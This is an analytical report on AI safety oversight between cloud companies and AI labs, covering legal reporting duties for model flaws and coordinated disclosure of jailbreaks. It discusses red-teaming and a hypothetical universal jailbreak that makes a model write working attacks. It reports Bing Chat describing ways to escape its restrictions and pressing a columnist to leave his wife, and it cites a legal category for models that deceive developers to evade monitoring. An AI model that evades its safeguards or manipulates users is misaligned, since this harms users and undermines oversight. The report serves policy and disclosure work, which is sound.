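Microsoft ran the test and could also have told OpenAI's directors about it. Reid Hoffman sat on both companies' boards in 2022, though it is unclear whether he knew. Microsoft may have assumed that telling anyone at OpenAI was enough and that informing the directors was Altman's job. That would be reasonable between ordinary business partners, but it meant that the people legally responsible for OpenAI's mission heard about the test by chance.

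The India test was one of the warning signs that led the directors to dismiss Altman briefly in November 2023, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Senior employees had also complained about how he managed the company, and the directors' stated reason was that he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft had described the joint safety board to the British government as a working safeguard only weeks earlier, on 26 October, according to Futurum Group's *Microsoft’s AI Safety Policies*.

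### Evidence from Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026, added sworn evidence about the safety board. Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, claimed its leaders had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich themselves.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified by video that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Murati now runs a competing AI company, but her evidence is stronger than the anonymous accounts of the same period because she was under oath and describing a conversation she took part in.

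Her testimony covers what Altman told her. It does not establish that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a review, although Musk's lawyer argued that the company had. David Schizer, an expert on non-profit organisations whom Musk's side paid to testify, said directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming the lawyer's account was correct, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

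Microsoft went ahead in India without the safety board, and the head of OpenAI allegedly tried to avoid the board with GPT-4 Turbo. The safety board could apparently do little if one partner decided that a review was unnecessary and the other did not object. OpenAI's directors were not a reliable safeguard either. Natasha McCauley, a director until November 2023, said in her deposition that they "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

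The trial revealed less about Microsoft. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers at the start that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The Microsoft emails that attracted attention were about capability and competition. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical" that OpenAI was close to AGI and thought OpenAI was treating Microsoft as little more than a source of processors. Executives also worried about losing out to Amazon's cloud. Two Microsoft employees were among the final witnesses, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but none of these reports describes testimony on when Microsoft learned of a safety problem in OpenAI's models.

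The jury rejected Musk's claims in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's charitable mission, so the verdict does not settle whether OpenAI or Microsoft followed their joint safety procedures.

### The launch of Bing's chatbot

Microsoft launched Bing Chat, built on a version of GPT-4, in February 2023. The chatbot soon argued with users, described ways to escape its restrictions, and tried to persuade a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. In response, Microsoft capped how many messages people could send per day and per conversation, and later relaxed the caps, according to Neowin.

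In June 2023, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's staff had warned Microsoft against rushing out a chatbot based on an unreleased version of GPT-4 (Dixit, 2023). They thought the model needed more training, but Microsoft went ahead, according to Engadget (*OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*).

The Journal's sources were unnamed, and people at OpenAI had a reason to blame Microsoft for an embarrassing launch that used their model. The report is still plausible, because the chatbot misbehaved much as one would expect of a model that needed more training. If Kokotajlo is right about India, Microsoft had also received reports of strange behaviour from its own users before the launch.

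This is hard to reconcile with a joint review. Shaw said that the safety board's predecessor had reviewed and approved the first release based on GPT-4, in early 2023. Either OpenAI's representatives approved the launch while their colleagues were advising delay, or the reviewers considered bizarre answers a quality problem for Microsoft to handle. The second explanation seems more likely, since the board's task was to look for major risks and an argumentative chatbot may not have seemed like one. But Shaw's claim about the review is not strong evidence, because he made it in the same statement as his mistaken denial about India.

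In 2023, OpenAI reportedly thought that Microsoft, its investor, was moving too fast. This was roughly the reverse of the situation in 2026, when Amazon thought that the safeguards of Anthropic, a lab it had invested in, had failed. OpenAI was poorly placed to insist that Microsoft slow down, because Microsoft supplied its computing and invested another $10 billion in it in 2023. OpenAI's lawyers brought up this dependence at the trial when they questioned Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at the company. She agreed that commercial products needed Microsoft's computing power, but said that OpenAI's mission did not necessarily need it.

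The warning seems to have stayed private until the Journal's report, four months after the launch. If OpenAI had publicly called the product premature, it would have been criticising its main supplier and drawing attention to the faults of its own unreleased model. A lab can therefore have much the same reasons to stay silent as a cloud investor.

Microsoft did at least control the product, so it could impose the message caps without waiting for OpenAI to change the model.

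### Shane Jones and the image generator

Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, had more trouble finding anyone who would take responsibility. He did red teaming, which means testing a product by trying to make it misbehave. In late 2023 he began testing Copilot Designer, a Microsoft tool that makes pictures from written descriptions and was built on OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 3.

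Jones reported a vulnerability in DALL-E 3 that let him get past the safeguards against harmful images, according to Quartz. He also reported harmful images that appeared without bypassing the safeguards. He said that the prompt "car accident" sometimes produced a picture that included a sexualised image of a woman, and that text about abortion rights tended to produce demons and monsters. He also got the tool to make pictures of teenagers playing with assault rifles.

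He first told his managers. According to AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, they said that the tool was derived from DALL-E 3 and that he should take the matter to OpenAI. He did so through the channel they gave him and received no response, so he wrote an open letter to OpenAI's board. By January 2024 his concerns about DALL-E 3 were public. Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter* reports his allegation that Microsoft's legal team had blocked his attempts to alert the public.

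On 6 March 2024 Jones wrote to Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, and to Microsoft's board. He told Khan that he had repeatedly urged Microsoft to withdraw Copilot Designer until it had better safeguards, and that the company had refused. According to WHDH, he also objected that Microsoft was marketing the tool as safe, including for children, despite risks it knew about.

According to Fortune (2024), Microsoft replied that it had advised Jones to use its "robust internal reporting channels" to get the problems investigated and fixed. This seems to conflict with AIWI's account, in which Jones first raised the problems inside the company and his managers sent him elsewhere. Both accounts could be true, because a company of Microsoft's size has several reporting channels and his managers may not have been the right one. OpenAI's lack of a response to Jones also does not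 prove that it ignored the vulnerability, since it could have investigated without telling him.

The answer Jones got from his managers was only partly right. OpenAI could retrain DALL-E 3, but Microsoft decided whether to keep offering Copilot Designer, how to advertise it, and what warnings to put on it. Jones was asking Microsoft to make those decisions, and a message to OpenAI could not settle them.

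Microsoft's conflict of interest was also simpler than Amazon's. Microsoft sold Copilot Designer and had invested in the lab whose model it was built on, so bad publicity would hurt the company as both a seller and a shareholder. Amazon also sold models that competed with Fable 5, and its chief executive took the warning to the Treasury secretary within two days of the model's release. Jones took about three months to reach the FTC and had to write the letter himself.

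The comparison is somewhat unfair to Microsoft, because offensive pictures are less dangerous than help with cyberattacks, so there was less reason to hurry. But outsiders could check Jones's complaint more easily than Amazon's. Anyone with access to Copilot Designer could type "car accident" several times and look at the results, whereas Amazon's report on Fable 5 doesn't appear to be public.

### A panel to decide whether AGI exists

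Microsoft and OpenAI did turn to outsiders on one disputed question, whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. Their contracts gave Microsoft certain rights only until that happened, so a great deal of money could depend on the timing. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the published versions of the rule.

| Date | How the companies would know that AGI exists | What depended on it |
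|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI's announcement gave no test | OpenAI planned to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies" |
| 2023, reported in December 2024 | OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion | Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent panel of experts verifies it | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to research |
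| April 2026 | Not mentioned | No longer the revenue payments or exclusivity; research rights uncertain |

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Two companies could argue for years about whether a particular model met that definition, though it may be adequate as a statement of purpose. The profit test was easier to apply because it used a sum of money. But it had little to do with what a system could do, since a modest model might make more profit than a very capable one.

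Under the October 2025 terms, both companies would have had a stake in whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. If OpenAI could show that it had, it could stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, sell its models more freely and keep its newest research to itself. Otherwise, Microsoft would have kept its share of revenue, its limits on OpenAI's sales and its access to research for longer. Before those terms, as TechRadar explained, OpenAI could have declared AGI unilaterally. Microsoft had good reason to want someone else to check such a claim, and OpenAI would have needed a credible reviewer to get Microsoft to accept it.

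When the companies disagreed about AGI, one's gain was the other's loss, so each wanted protection from the other's judgement. They had no such reason to bring outsiders into their safety reviews, because both profited when a product launched. Users might have wanted an independent reviewer, but they had no part in negotiating the contract. An outside panel on safety would therefore probably have needed pressure from a government or from customers.

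The panel's independence was also limited because it would act only after OpenAI declared AGI. OpenAI could therefore decide when or whether the panel acted. Microsoft and OpenAI did not announce who would sit on the panel, who would choose or pay its members, or what evidence they could demand. Without access to the models and test results, the experts would have had to rely on material OpenAI selected.

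In February 2026, the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it existed were unchanged. The April amendment, which they announced jointly, made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean the AGI clause was dead, and noted that The Verge had reached the same conclusion.

He is probably right about the payments and the exclusive licence, but the April announcement does not mention the panel. If the October terms on research still apply, the panel now only has to decide whether Microsoft's research rights end before 2030.

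## Who is legally obliged to report a safety problem, and to whom?

When Shane Jones reported what he had found in DALL-E 3, no American statute dealt specifically with safety incidents in AI models. California and New York have since each passed a law requiring developers to report such incidents, and the European Union's AI Act puts a similar duty on developers. Under these laws, a cloud company that hosts a lab's model and owns part of the lab does not have to report a flaw in the model. The lab usually doesn't have to either until the flaw has done harm.

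In a hypothetical case for comparing the rules, a cloud company owns 15% of a listed lab, sells the lab's best model on its platform, and trains its own models. Its security team finds a universal jailbreak that makes the lab's model find software vulnerabilities and write working attacks on them. No attacker is known to have used it.

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some rules cover only large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Anthropic and OpenAI both earn far more than that.

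A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" in one of its own models to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report, an amount Anthropic took in about every twelve minutes in the first nine months of 2026.

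The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

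The jailbreak in the example is none of these. The last kind comes closest because it can apply before anyone is hurt, but it covers a model that deceives its developer, whereas in the example a user has got past the model's safeguards.

Even a successful attack might not meet the definition of a catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. Falls in share prices don't count towards the $1 billion. In a cyberattack, the model must also have acted with "no meaningful human oversight". If a criminal used the jailbreak to write an attack, launched it himself and did $2 billion of damage, the lab might still not have to report it.

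Under SB 53, a cloud company has the reporting duty only for models it has trained itself that pass the computing threshold. It does not acquire the duty by hosting a lab's model, supplying the chips that trained it or owning shares in the lab. The law is less clear about a company that retrains a lab's model under licence, as Microsoft could with OpenAI's. The original training run counts towards the threshold along with later modifications, so Microsoft might become the developer of the modified version. SB 53 doesn't specify how much retraining that would take.

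A host can also delay the lab's report by not telling the lab about an incident, because the 15-day reporting period starts only when the lab discovers it. On Bedrock, Amazon keeps prompts to Fable 5 that Anthropic cannot read. If the evidence of a critical incident were only in those prompts and Amazon did not tell Anthropic, the 15 days might never start, and Amazon would not have broken SB 53.

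The cloud company could report voluntarily, since the state must also give members of the public a way to report. But the form is for critical safety incidents and must include the date and the reasons the event qualifies, so a jailbreak that no one has used doesn't fit. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review anyone else's.

The lab alone also has several continuing duties. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This last rule gives a private warning some legal effect, because once the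 cloud company has shown the lab a universal jailbreak, the lab can hardly claim in good faith that nobody has found one.

### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), copies California's definitions almost word for word. The act therefore doesn't cover the jailbreak, for the same reasons as in California, and the cloud company again has duties only for models it trained itself.

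New York's deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours from when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's. Reports go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

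The first version would also have required reports of critical failures of technical controls and unauthorised use of a model, and it would have protected employees who reported dangers, according to the National Law Review. The final version left out both provisions. Under the first version, a universal jailbreak could plausibly have counted as a failed control, and the lab might have had to report it before any attack. The new office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so it might still require reports of serious jailbreaks, though probably only from developers.

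The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) will also require a privately held lab to tell the state who owns 5% or more of it, but a publicly traded lab need only name owners of 50% or more. If OpenAI is still private in January, it will presumably have to name Microsoft. Anthropic listed its shares six weeks before the Act takes effect, so it won't have to name Amazon or Google. Anthropic's securities filings show their stakes, but an official who received a warning from Amazon would have to know to look there.

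### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible fixes "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. A model has systemic risk, roughly, if it is capable enough for its failures to do widespread harm. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name.

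A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This threshold is lower than the American ones because a single death is enough and an attack directed by a person can count. But a jailbreak that nobody has used still isn't a serious incident.

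The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Companies that sign it promise to file a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (such as theft of the model's weights), ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The code is voluntary, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft have signed it.

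The code also contains the rule that comes closest to covering the jailbreak itself. A lab that has signed the code must give the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable, and update the report if it has reason to think this justification no longer holds. A universal jailbreak could easily undermine a justification that depended on the model's safeguards. A lab that knew about the jailbreak might then have to tell the AI Office before anyone was hurt.

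The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion, roughly a thousand times California's maximum fine for a single violation.

A cloud company does not become the provider of a lab's model by selling it under the lab's name. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. A company that builds a lab's model into its own product, as Amazon does with Alexa+, has a right, but no duty, to complain to the AI Office that the lab has broken the Act.

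EU data protection law does put one relevant duty on the host. If the flaw led to a leak of customers' personal data on Bedrock, Amazon, as the processor, would have to tell the affected customers without undue delay, but it would not have to tell the lab.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), does not oblige companies to report anything. Section 3 sets up a voluntary arrangement for labs to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The section does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

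Section 2(d) directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities within 30 days, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse did not yet exist when Andy Jassy spoke to the Treasury secretary on 11 June. The White House (2026) announced it in July under the name Gold Eagle. It collects reports of vulnerabilities found with AI, checks them, removes duplicates and helps get the flaws fixed.

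American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* noted that the announcement didn't name any participating companies or explain how to enrol. By September, another Wiley Rein alert, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), was advising companies that Gold Eagle did not replace existing disclosure programmes or the usual channels for reporting cyber incidents.

The cloud company could send Gold Eagle any software vulnerabilities that the jailbroken model had found, but it is less clear whether it could send the jailbreak itself. The order does not define "software vulnerabilities", and a lab can't fix a model's behaviour the way a programmer fixes a faulty line of code. In June, Anthropic promised both to take part in the clearinghouse and to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, which suggests it did not expect the clearinghouse to handle every jailbreak.

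The lack of a duty to report made little difference in June, when the government responded to Amazon's warning with an export order a day later. But knowingly making a materially false statement to federal officials is a crime, even in a voluntary report. This should deter a cloud investor from inventing a flaw in a rival's model. Prosecuting an investor for describing a real but minor flaw in alarming terms would be much harder.

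### What securities law restricts

The cloud company in the example also owns shares in the lab, so it has to be careful about trading them. The main American rule is the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5, which bans fraud in buying or selling shares, including shares in private companies. Courts have applied it to insider trading, which means trading on material non-public information in breach of a duty of trust or confidence.

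Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. If an event is uncertain, courts consider both its probability and the size of its effect, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Suppose the jailbreak has a 10% chance of leading to a government order that cuts the lab's value by 10%. The expected loss is 1% of the lab's value, or $17.5 billion for Anthropic at its value after its first day of trading. Courts don't apply a fixed percentage, but many investors would want to know about a loss of that size.

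Whether the company can legally sell its shares in the lab depends partly on how it learned of the flaw. If it used confidential access, such as an unreleased model or an engineer working inside the lab, selling before the flaw became public would probably be illegal, and passing the information to someone else to trade on could be too. If it found the flaw by testing the public version, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, its position is more like that of an analyst who buys a product, finds a fault and sells the maker's shares, which is normally lawful. A company with so many ties to the lab would struggle to prove that it relied only on public access, so its lawyers would probably tell it not to trade. For Amazon and Google, the lock-up on most of their Anthropic shares already prevents many sales.

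None of this obliges the investor to reveal the flaw, because it can comply by not trading. The Supreme Court held in *Chiarella v. United States* (1980) that merely possessing non-public information does not create a duty to disclose it. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), it held that silence alone does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. An investor that doesn't trade can therefore keep the flaw secret indefinitely, as long as it doesn't mislead anyone, for example by telling its own shareholders that the model has no known weaknesses.

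A flaw that matters to the lab's shareholders may also be too small to matter to the investor's shareholders. Before the listing, Amazon's Anthropic shares were worth about 5% of Amazon's market value. If Anthropic's value fell by 10%, Amazon would lose about 0.5% of its market value, which it might reasonably consider immaterial in its own filings.

The lab faces more legal risk than the cloud company. A company selling shares to the public can be liable for leaving a required material fact out of its prospectus, even if the omission was innocent. If the cloud company warned the lab of a safety problem shortly before a listing, the lab would have to consider whether to amend the prospectus. After listing, the lab must avoid misleading investors and meet the disclosure rules for its regular filings, but it has no general duty to announce every material problem immediately. The SEC's 2023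 rule on cyber incidents requires a listed company to report an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule covers incidents on the company's own systems, so a jailbreak that nobody has used would not normally qualify.

Another rule, Regulation FD, stops a listed company from giving material news to selected shareholders unless it also publishes the news or the recipients agree to keep it confidential. Anthropic therefore has good reason to get a confidentiality agreement from Amazon before discussing a serious flaw, but that agreement could make it harder for Amazon to warn a government.

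### The duties compared

The table applies each set of rules to a flaw in the lab's model.

| Rules | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Does the duty reach the cloud company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for imminent danger | $1m per violation | Only for models it develops |
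| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office in New York's Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority for imminent danger | $1m, then $3m per later violation | Only for models it develops |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The provider | Serious incident; under the code, also a weakened case for the model's safety | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for incidents under the code | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Only for models of which it is the provider |
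| Executive order of June 2026 | Nobody | None | None | Clearinghouse takes voluntary reports | None | No |
| US securities law | The lab, in its own disclosures | Share sale, regular filing or misleading statement | Depends on the filing | Investors and the SEC | Fines, damages and, for wilful violations, prison | Restricts its trading as an investor; no general duty to reveal the flaw |

### Confidentiality and competition law

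Confidentiality clauses commonly allow disclosures that the law requires, but the law does not require the cloud company to report the flaw. If the company learned of the flaw through confidential access, it might breach its contract by warning a government, unless the contract had an exception for safety or security. The relevant terms between Amazon and Anthropic are not public, and Anthropic is not known to have accused Amazon of breaking them in June.

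The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats with the government or each other under its rules, and it exempts what they give the government from public records requests. However, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) warned that these protections do not apply automatically, and that it is uncertain whether a report sent through Gold Eagle's university-run platform counts as sharing with the federal government. The Act also doesn't override confidentiality clauses in contracts between companies.

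Whether the Act covers jailbreaks is also uncertain. Its definition of a cyber threat indicator includes methods of defeating a "security control", meaning one that protects an information system or the information in it. A classifier that stops a model from writing attack code mainly protects other people's systems. A company could argue that such a classifier still counts as a security control, but Congress probably did not have that reading in mind in 2015.

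The protections will expire after 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends them again, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House has passed an extension through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill, but the Senate had not begun floor debate on its version by early November. Banks and utilities are among the industries asking for the longer extension (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

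Competition law is a smaller obstacle to sharing safety problems than companies sometimes suggest. It restricts agreements between rivals that harm competition, and sharing commercial secrets can help rivals reach or enforce such agreements. Amazon could send Anthropic the prompts in a jailbreak with little legal risk. It should be more careful about discussing Anthropic's release dates or prices, or agreeing with other labs to hold back their models until all of them have a fix. The 2015 Act exempts exchanges of cyber threat information from federal competition law, but does not permit rivals to exchange prices, customer lists or future competitive plans.

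Telling the government carries even less risk under American competition law. Courts generally protect companies that petition the government, even to hurt a competitor, unless the petition is a sham. So Anthropic would have had a weak competition case against Amazon over Amazon's warning, even if it could have shown that Amazon acted out of rivalry. This protection lets companies report real dangers without fear of being sued, but it also removes one deterrent to self-serving warnings.

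### Whose employees does the law protect?

SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose jobs involve assessing, managing or dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, a frontier developer must not punish them for reporting it or use a contract to stop them. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their manager or a covered colleague with power to investigate. This protection does not cover reports to the press or another company.

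The law most clearly protects a safety researcher at Anthropic who reports a danger from Claude. An Amazon engineer who reports the same danger is less clearly protected. Amazon would have to count as a frontier developer because of its own models, and the danger would have to come from "the frontier developer's activities". The engineer could argue that storing Claude and selling access to it are Amazon's activities, since the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes the storage and deployment of a model. That reading is plausible but not certain. The engineer would be safer reporting a violation of law, because California's general whistleblower statute covers employees of any company.

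The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. New York's general labour law does protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but only when the report is about their own employer's practices.

EU rules go further in protecting people who report another company's breaches. The whistleblower directive, which applies to breaches of the AI Act, protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including the staff of a company's contractors and suppliers. An Amazon engineer in Dublin who worked on Anthropic's computing could therefore be protected if she reported that Anthropic had broken the Act. She would not clearly be protected if she reported a jailbreak that broke no law.

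American securities law also protects whistleblowers outside the lab. If the lab misled its shareholders about a flaw, an employee of the cloud company could tell the SEC, and SEC rules forbid anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to stop her. If her information led to penalties above $1 million, she could receive 10% to 30% of the money. Only individuals qualify for these awards, so the cloud company could not claim one if it reported the lab.

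## How should a cloud investor disclose a flaw it has found?

No law specifies what a cloud investor must do with a jailbreak that nobody has used yet, so the investor has to choose its own procedure. Computer security specialists have argued over a similar problem for decades. Publishing a flaw in another company's software too early can help attackers, but waiting for a company that never fixes it leaves users exposed. The usual answer is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the product's maker first and everyone else after an agreed time or event.

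### How coordinated disclosure works

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maker, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. The maker acknowledges the report, reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is.
3. The maker writes and tests a fix. If several companies' products have the flaw, a coordinator can get them to release their fixes together, so that one company's fix doesn't alert attackers to the others.
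4. Meanwhile a deadline is running, which the two sides have agreed or the finder has announced.
5. The maker releases the fix, and the finder or the maker publishes the details. If the deadline passes without a fix, the finder may publish anyway.

The best-known coordinator is CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, which has taken reports and arranged fixes since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, point out that under this system no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely. Without the deadline, a company would have little reason to hurry to fix a flaw that nobody else knows about.

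Finders cut the deadline to days when attackers are already exploiting a flaw, because secrecy then does little except keep victims from defending themselves. They may also warn users before a fix exists, so that users can switch the product off or watch for attacks.

### Project Zero

Google's Project Zero has looked for unknown flaws in widely used software since 2014. It reports flaws in Windows to Microsoft and flaws in iPhones to Apple. Google competes with both companies, so either could call an embarrassing report sabotage. Project Zero deals with this by publishing its rules in advance and applying them to every company, including Google. The table gives the policy as the team last announced it, in July 2025.

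| Situation | What Project Zero publishes |
|---|---|
| It has just reported a flaw | Within about a week, the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details (a trial that began in July 2025) |
| The maker fixes the flaw within 90 days | Technical details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it |
| The maker misses the 90-day deadline | Technical details at once, unless a fix will arrive within a 14-day grace period |
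| Attackers are already exploiting the flaw | Technical details after 7 days if there is no fix, with a possible 3-day extension, or 30 days after a fix that meets the deadline |

In January 2015, under an earlier version of these rules, Project Zero published a flaw in Windows when the 90 days ran out, two days before Microsoft planned to release its fix. Microsoft had asked it to wait, and complained that publishing anyway felt more like a "gotcha" than a principle. But Google had not picked the date to hurt Microsoft, because the same deadline applied to every company. The following month Project Zero added the grace period, also for every company.

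A fixed rule removes some of the choices that make people suspicious, such as when to publish and whether to make an exception. But Project Zero still decides which products to examine, and a team with bad motives could look harder at its rivals' products than at its own.

Amazon is not known to have had a public rule of this kind for AI models in June. If such a rule had required a call to officials within two days, outsiders would have had much less reason to wonder why Andy Jassy called them.

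### Where AI models differ

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed adapting the process to AI because people were reporting AI harms largely ad hoc. Some steps don't carry over easily.

A programmer can usually remove a software flaw by correcting the faulty code, but Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks. If a new classifier stops 99% of attempts to use a technique, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. The real odds may be much lower, because a lab can ban an account after a few blocked attempts. For Amazon's technique, Anthropic also says that what little gets past its new classifier isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Still, the finder and the lab have to agree on what counts as a fix, such as a maximum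 success rate over a set number of attempts.

A 90-day disclosure deadline is probably too long for a hosted model, though nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. Software users may take weeks to install an update, but a lab can change its own service for everyone at once. Cloud platforms that host the model may need the change too.

Publishing a flaw in a model is riskier than publishing one in ordinary software. Attackers often need skill to turn a technical description of a software flaw into an attack, but a jailbreak may be a paragraph of text that anyone can paste into a chat window. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest keeping full prompts and harmful answers secret, while letting researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or an agreed period has passed.

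The same technique may also work on several labs' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. A finder who tells only one lab leaves the others exposed. This is awkward for a cloud investor, since one of the exposed models may be its own.

A jailbreak's severity depends on what people can already do without it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so finding it with a jailbroken model would give an attacker nothing new.

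### Reporting channels for outsiders

The most detailed proposals come from *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper with 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and policy. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, presented it as a call for AI developers to do more for independent researchers. It makes three proposals:

- Researchers should submit standardised flaw reports and follow good-faith rules, such as not harming real users and protecting privacy. They should also give the company a chance to act before they publish.
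- AI companies should run disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw, and should promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.
- A Disclosure Coordination Center should pass each report to all the companies and other groups that the flaw affects.

A cloud investor needs the legal promise less than an independent researcher does, because it has lawyers and a contract with the lab. But it could benefit from the coordination centre. If Amazon sent a jailbreak to a neutral body that passed it to every affected lab, nobody could accuse Amazon of choosing who heard about it.

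Part of this now exists. According to Myers, writing for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the team planned a prototype website for flaw reports and was discussing a pilot of the centre with partners. In July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released FLARE-AI, which lets anyone send a single report to everyone who needs it (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). The accompanying paper, *FLARE-AI* (2026), audited 12 existing reporting systems and found that groups receiving reports rarely shared them with others who needed them.

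According to Carnegie Mellon University, FLARE-AI can send reports to CERT/CC, among other recipients. CERT/CC's experts review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. But at its release, FLARE-AI delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to take them.

The labs' own reporting channels vary widely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. For biological, chemical and nuclear dangers, both companies require researchers to sign non-disclosure agreements, and Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. The HackerOne programme that Anthropic opened for Fable 5 after the June order requires no such agreement. Anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak, tell other affected labs, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic.

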